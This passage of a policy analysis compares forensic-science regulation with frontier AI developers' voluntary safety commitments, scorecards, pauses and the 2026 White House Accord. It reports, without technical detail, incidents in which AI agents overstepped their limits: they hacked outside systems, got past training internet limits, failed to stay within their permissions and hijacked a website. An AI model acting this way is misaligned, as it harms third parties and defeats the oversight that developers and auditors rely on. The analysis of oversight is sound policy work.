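Police have less reason to drop a careless laboratory than chemical manufacturers had to drop careless distributors. If a laboratory wrongly reports that a driver was over the limit, the driver may lose a licence or a job, while the police force that bought the test records a solved case.

Police do care about errors. They lose cases when evidence is discredited, and after Randox they had to manage a huge retesting operation. But they face these consequences only if someone discovers the mistake, often years later, whereas a cheaper or faster test helps this year's budget. This helps explain why tight budgets shaped the British market more than the Regulator's code did.

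Police forces also provide forensic services themselves, which further weakens pressure from the customer. Pugh, who ran the Metropolitan Police's forensic services for 17 years before he became Regulator, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the police had ended up as "provider and buyer", with no independent assessment of which was the better solution. He said that a chief constable could simply set up a laboratory, as long as it met the code. It seems unclear how much of the work police now do. At the same hearing, Bailey put it at about three quarters, but Pugh doubted that the police were dominant.

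Police forces no longer have much choice of outside provider. One company, Eurofins, provides more than 80% of external forensic services, according to the committee's second report, *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026). Forensic Magazine's *UK Committee* describes the committee's concern that the Regulator might be unwilling to punish a company on which the courts depend. Bailey has denied seeing any sign of regulatory capture. But even a determined regulator would hesitate to close a laboratory if nobody else could do its work.

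The government plans a National Forensic Service to bring police forensic provision together, but it will not be fully in place until 2034 (Miller, 2026, *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*). The Lords committee wanted a firm separation between the new service and the police. The government was less keen and said it would rely on the Regulator, including the power to issue compliance notices, which the Regulator had not used by July 2025.

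Defendants and the experts they hire have the strongest reason to look for mistakes. Pugh called defence experts a critical source of information because they examine a laboratory's work closely and sometimes find faults that extend well beyond the case at hand. But legal aid pays them less than prosecutors pay equivalent experts. Many work alone or in very small firms, and the code doesn't yet apply to their reviews because Pugh feared the cost of complying might drive them out of business. Courts have also heard few challenges under the new admissibility rules, partly because of backlogs. A driver who pleads guilty because of a laboratory report may never have anyone check it.

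## What have frontier AI developers promised, and what have they kept?

Forensic laboratories in England and Wales have one written code, which a public official can enforce. Frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, instead have several overlapping sets of promises. They made some to governments that took no power to enforce them, and wrote others on their own.

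### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders (a practice known as red-teaming);
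2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use them for;
7. do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
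8. use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

It's not clear which models the three-page document covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" meant July 2023, that included nearly every flagship model since. If it meant the day a model was released, a company slightly behind its competitors had promised nothing about its next model. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

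The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many had already signed the White House commitments, but the newcomers included Elon Musk's xAI and developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

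Each promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in France the following February. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. For example, a framework might require staff to test whether each new model can give a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that must be ready before the company releases a model that can.

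The Seoul signatories had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. This is a much stronger promise than any in the White House document, but each company sets its own thresholds, just as food companies decided for themselves which of their products were healthy.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework, fewer than had signed in Seoul.

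### What companies could show by the end of 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three: whether a company takes cybersecurity measures to protect the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every question, for a total of 480 scores.

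A company got a point only if it had published evidence itself by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, news stories and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, since it's hard to say what a company has to do to "advance privacy".

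The average score was 53%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%) |
| 60–79% | Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%), Meta (67%) |
| 40–59% | IBM (53%), Nvidia (50%), Salesforce (50%), Adobe (probably 50%), Cohere (43%) |
| Under 40% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37% each), Apple (13%) |

Adobe's score is uncertain because the researchers give it as 36.7%, but their group averages are correct only if it was 50%. Apple signed five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time than the others.

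The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first seven signatories also did better than the eight that joined in September, by 69% to 45%. These gaps don't show that joining made any company more careful, because Forum membership itself earned some companies a point, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better.

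Eight of the companies automatically passed all four questions about marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models. Palantir was one of them, and four of its 11 points, out of a possible 30, came from these questions.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 had published no evidence that met the researchers' criteria, and none had published enough to pass all three questions. The researchers give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average can't exceed 21% and the lower figure must be right.

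Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Half the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, which is surprising because companies have a reason to publicize these rewards: few people will report weaknesses for a reward they don't know about.

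A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company with excellent security may say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, so a zero there is stronger evidence of a broken promise. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, failed two of that commitment's seven questions, on reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

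A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models.

The researchers also had no earlier scores for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much difference the commitments had made. Studies of Responsible Care could at least compare members with non-members.

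A more recent scorecard ranks some companies very differently. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which some of the same researchers worked on, measures how much developers disclose about their data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although a change in the questions may explain part of the fall. IBM, which had been in the middle of the White House table, scored highest, with 95, and the Forum's members were no longer at the top. A company can evidently do well on the White House commitments while disclosing little about how it built its models.

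### Late and missing safety reports

Companies usually report their safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. Several of these came late in 2025, or not at all:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.
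- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.
- xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. It also released its Grok 4 model in July and took until August to publish a model card.

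Google defended itself by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI by saying GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model. Neither term has an agreed meaning, so a company can decide that a promise doesn't apply to the model it wants to release. OpenAI had a reasonable point, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. Google's defense was weaker, because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling it experimental did not reduce any risk to them.

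A three-week delay probably does little harm if the tests were thorough. But outsiders can't know that until they see the results, and by then the model is already in use.

### Promises that gave way

In 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

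A company with a big lead can stop for a few months and still be ahead, so it loses relatively little by stopping. A company in a close race could lose customers and investors if it paused, and Anthropic is now free to carry on in that situation.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the rest don't, somebody still builds the dangerous model, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic also promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks. Outsiders can examine these documents, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

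Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Each company had written its own framework and could change it, much as GEDmatch's owners could change their terms of service, so neither violated its framework by changing it.

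### Training pauses and a shelved release

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their most valuable work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

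In late September OpenAI said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Reuters.

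These decisions were probably expensive, which makes them hard to dismiss as public relations. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time, and a delay gives competitors a chance to catch up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

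But the pauses came after things had already gone wrong. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and they had never promised to let an outsider confirm that the work had stopped. OpenAI restarted its largest run at the end of August and paused training again within a month.

Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If this is right, OpenAI's staff had done their job but its managers hadn't acted on the warnings, a problem that a promise to test models doesn't address.

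In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but that summer it paused some of its training. A company can behave better than its policy requires, but that does little to help anyone predict what it will do next time.

### How long people waited to hear about the incidents

The pauses followed several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) reached computer systems outside the company. The dates come from the companies' reports and from Fortune, the Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

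| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | Late September |
| An OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | By 25 September |

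OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Until then, OpenAI couldn't have told Hugging Face who was responsible. It had failed to monitor its agents, which is a different problem from failing to disclose what it knew.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Its earliest breach happened about three months before any of them became public, but the dates don't show how much of that time the company was unaware. They also don't show when it told the three organisations, which matters more because an organisation can't repair damage it doesn't know about.

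The companies eventually published a good deal. On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day. This was about six weeks after the attack, whereas the Randox investigation took years. Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, and reported a fourth in September.

Companies that signed the 2023 commitments agreed to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments set no deadline for sharing this information or for reporting incidents.

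In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The incident prompted the first action by President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of those leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of hacks and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, so it's not clear what would happen to a company that reported late.

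### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly suggested the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

It is one page long and commits each company to four layers of checks:

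1. Internal controls monitor the abilities of its models, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
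2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with what they reveal.

The agreement isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a false public promise as deception, as it did with Vitagene, but it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

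The Accord is a facilitated scheme in Bartle and Vass's classification. Its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time is a faint threat of legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as more or less settling the matter.

The third layer is the most important addition, because nobody outside the companies had a general duty to check the earlier promises. But the Accord doesn't specify who may audit, what they must test or what makes them independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to look at only a few of a developer's controls and finds them satisfactory, in a report that customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls. Two companies could therefore both keep the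 promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter rules on who can do them might bring her business. Her point is still correct. The companies will presumably pay their auditors directly, and Short and Toffel found that this makes outside monitors more lenient.

The companies also don't have to publish the audit reports. The Accord is weaker on this point than the 2023 commitments, which still formally apply to the companies that signed them. An unpublished report could help a board that wants to know the truth, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for what the auditor found.

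Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. The Accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since it concentrates on companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it does badly on precision and public verification.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually make their promises more precise. Those meetings carry a legal risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already brought competition lawsuits over alleged coordination between AI developers to "pace" their work.

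### What had happened by December 2026

Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter at its October meeting. The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord.

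On 3 December members of the task force met all six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed on:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
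| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

This is progress, because the original page had no deadlines. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have missed a public deadline. But the report of the meeting named no auditor and mentioned no completed assessment, so two months after the signing there was still no public sign that the third layer existed.

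The order of the deadlines is also a little strange, because a company could have its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If each company writes its own standards, an audit may show only that the company does what it says, even if it has promised very little. Responsible Care's certification had a similar weakness.

The Accord's first deadlines had not yet passed, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on this evidence. Companies also need time to hire competent auditors for work that hardly anyone has done before. Chemical companies, by comparison, had more than two years to pass their first compulsory audits.

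### How the promises do on the four tests

The Accord's coverage is good among the best-known American developers but patchy elsewhere. Only five of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments also signed the Accord, and xAI was the sixth signatory. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No foreign developer signed, although several had signed in Seoul. Many models are therefore available from companies outside the Accord.

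Compliance is mixed, and outsiders can't see much of it. Companies could document just over half of what the 2023 commitments asked for, but that figure includes points they got without having to do anything, and it only covers the period up to the end of 2024. Since then, a few safety reports have been late, but the largest developers have mostly published them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents that were embarrassing and probably bad for business.

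It's much harder to show that the commitments had an effect, and nobody has yet measured whether companies that signed caused less harm than they would have otherwise. The incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in the White House study, but this doesn't prove the commitments were useless. The two companies may have had more capable agents than others, or looked harder for problems and admitted more of them.

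The incidents do reveal a gap in the promises. The breaches at Hugging Face and the three other organisations happened while the companies were testing what their models could do. The 2023 signatories had promised to test models for hacking ability, but not to keep those tests away from other people's computers, so a company could keep the commitment and still do this sort of damage. The Accord's first layer now covers the problem, at least on paper.

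The written promises look weakest in their durability. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise when keeping it became a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements for much the same reason. The pauses show that both companies will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but they paused at their own discretion and after an incident had made the danger hard to ignore.

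Signatories have given up very little under the Accord so far. That could change when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a competitor is about to match. The board committee would then have to make sure the company fixed the fault, but the Accord does not require the company to delay the release.

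## Does the frontier AI industry meet the conditions for self-regulation?

Frontier AI meets two of the six conditions for effective self-regulation reasonably well, because its leading companies are few and share a stake in public trust. It does badly on the other four because outsiders can't easily see breaches, sanctions are weak, companies gain a lot by moving first, and many of the potential victims couldn't respond.

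### A few companies with a shared stake

In 2026 the companies behaved as though one developer's accident threatened them all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, published the best-known call for the whole industry to slow down. By then OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to its chief lobbyist, cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

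Frontier AI developers have good reason to cooperate, since an alarming accident at one can lead legislators to write rules for all of them. Barnett and King measured whether an accident at one chemical company cost the others money, but nobody has done this for AI developers. An accident at one developer might even help its competitors, because a business that loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude.

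The industry is also small. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which keeps most newcomers out. Alberto Romero argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier.

The further behind the leaders a developer can be and still build a dangerous model, the more companies a code needs to cover. If a developer a year behind can build a model that helps criminals hack hospitals, a code that binds only the leaders won't stop that developer. Some of the developers behind the leaders are Chinese, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Romero, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

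### What outsiders can't see

An AI company's most serious breaches, such as skipping a safety test or continuing to train a model after promising to stop, may leave no trace outside the company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

Even when an AI agent damages someone else's property, the public may not find out who was responsible. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that company officials had kept this quiet.

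The most serious attempt to fix this is Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic, a promise OpenAI soon matched. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) describes evaluators with their own desks and laptops, nearly the same access as employees to training and incident reports, and the right to publish unfavorable findings. This would resemble the nuclear institute's inspections more than a yearly audit.

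AI companies may so far be falling short of their promises on outside evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, at a cost of $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

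Evaluators also need a rule clear enough that they can tell when a company has broken it. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on how fast AI systems improve themselves, modelled on the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody has a way to measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count missiles.

### Penalties, prizes and victims

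The White House Accord sets no penalties. Unlike a broker that leaves FINRA, a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could stay in business.

Researchers may be better placed than competitors to punish a careless developer, because every company wants to hire them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Staff can also resign in protest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers did so shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. However, resignations also remove people who might have objected to later bad decisions.

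The government has shown that it can impose real costs on AI companies. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. These actions do little to support a voluntary code, because the government was responding to the models' capabilities, not to a company breaking its commitments.

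AI companies gain a great deal from moving first. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and each new capability helps justify a higher price. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Moving first is worth even more if AI can do AI research, because the company with the best model can then use it to extend its lead. Thomas writes that competition has already led OpenAI to spend less time on safety tests before a release.

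Some victims are better able to respond than others. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the attack and announced it. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess, but if anything like it happened, most of the victims would never have been customers of the company responsible. They could sue, but Thomas notes that a developer won't worry much about damages it could never afford to pay.

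### The case for letting companies police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation usually begin with the speed of AI development. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes, argues that new capabilities appear faster than agencies can write rules. It calls for independent checks as well as promises. Amodei favours regulation, but his *Policy on the AI Exponential* also portrays politicians as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

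The companies also have most of the expertise. Much of what a regulator would need to know is secret or exists only in the heads of staff, and Thomas adds that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could understand it.

President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the Accord, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". They can point to the summer's training pauses, which no law required. They also think strict rules would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If they are right, a rule that delayed American companies by six months could do more harm than the accidents it prevented.

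Some critics of the big developers also distrust regulation, because they expect those developers to shape it. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could meet heavy requirements. Il Foglio doubts that stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. It prefers certified containment, quick incident reports and full liability for negligent releases.

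The speed of AI development is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to do without outside enforcement. An inspector can check whether a company tested the security of its test environment without understanding everything about the model inside. Secrecy also weakens the case for relying on the industry's expertise, because it stops outsiders from checking whether the experts are right.

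The argument about China applies to rules that slow development, but hardly to a duty to report break-ins. Several of the pauses came only after break-ins.

### Doubts from inside the industry

When Anthropic, a company known for its caution, dropped its promise to pause, it said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas). Its position was that it could not keep a burdensome rule that its competitors did not follow.

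On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

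The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They cited an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what most AI workers think. But they are the people who would have to make self-regulation work, and they were asking for outside help.

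Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He did not propose stopping. His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Governments, including China's, negotiate wider limits.

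Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps alone. Il Foglio finds that step credible because Anthropic gives up money and confidentiality by taking it, whereas the other two would also bind its competitors. Amodei wrote that regulating all the American frontier companies would be the most effective way to set the pace, since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In a later essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

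Anthropic might well profit from a rule that slowed its competitors or kept new ones out. Thomas doubts that the cost of complying would be much of a barrier when training a model already costs billions. That may be true for frontier developers, but smaller ones could still struggle to comply. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan part of an effort by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation.

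Amodei's self-interest is a good reason to examine the remedy he proposes, but less of a reason to doubt his description of the problem, because Anthropic did give up a demanding promise under competitive pressure. ARI claims that all three leading developers have weakened or circumvented their safety commitments in the past two years.

### What models of a race show

Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, have modelled a race between two rivals. According to The New Indian Express's summary, the result depends on the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control of the technology, and how sure the rivals are that a prize exists. The damage from losing control can exceed the value of winning.

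Two rivals may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. The leader may also pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. A very large advantage for the winner leaves the least room for agreement.

A simple example shows what a penalty can add to a promise. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100. If only one tests carefully, the one that rushes takes 80. But each company that rushes adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each company 100, an average loss of 10 each. The table gives A's payoff first.

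| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

A earns 20 more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both rush and get 30, although they could have had 50 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change this if there is no penalty for breaking it.

Any penalty above 20 solves the problem, whether a government imposes it or the companies agree to it in advance. The companies would have good reason to agree, because each could sign on condition that the other does, which carries no risk and raises its payoff from 30 to 50.

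A voluntary agreement can therefore work as well as a law in this example, as long as someone can detect a breach and collect the penalty. But a law can also bind a third company that refuses to sign, at least within the country that passes it.

The companies' willingness to sign doesn't show that the agreement is good for anyone else. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 in harm to the public, and each company that rushes gives the public benefits worth 60 by releasing its product sooner. Each company's rushing then does an average of 100 in harm, so the public is better off by 80 in total if both companies are careful than if both rush.

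If the chance of an accident is 2% instead of 10%, the average harm falls to 20 and the same agreement leaves the public worse off by 80. The companies would still want to sign it, because each would get 50 instead of 46. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

American competition law allows any company to slow AI development alone. An agreement between rivals to do so is much riskier because a court could see it as a deal to restrict output or hold back innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

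In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that AI developers could share model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques on a similar basis. It describes discussions of release dates, training spending or the pace of innovation as much riskier under antitrust law.

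Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

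Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow developers to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law in the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

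Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view in November. They opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, perhaps through the letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition, because of a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers.

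Guidance wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. It may be hard to prove that a post such as Elon Musk's "Dario is right" committed anyone to anything, but the case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage more specific promises.

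The law therefore leaves the most room for cooperation that requires little sacrifice from the companies, such as sharing a warning about a new hacking technique, and the least for an agreement on the pace of development, which is the kind that could reduce the reward for moving first. Legislation would avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another.

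### How far genetics and forensics are a guide

A company that decides on its own exceptions can usually find a good reason for one. The genetics company GEDmatch and the AI developer Anthropic both had reasons that many people would support. GEDmatch made an exception to its rules to help catch a violent attacker, and Anthropic dropped its promise so that a careful developer would not fall behind careless ones.

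Sanctions are also weak in both industries. FamilyTreeDNA kept working with the FBI after the Future of Privacy Forum removed it from a list of supporters, and an AI developer that left the Accord could carry on much as before. In both industries, the people at risk may have no dealings with the company. They include a man whose cousin uploads her DNA and the owner of a website that an AI agent hijacks.

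In forensics, accreditation didn't catch the alleged manipulation at Randox, and inspectors of AI companies could miss problems too. Evaluators who work inside an AI company should see more than a visiting assessor does, but they still depend on the company to show them the right systems.

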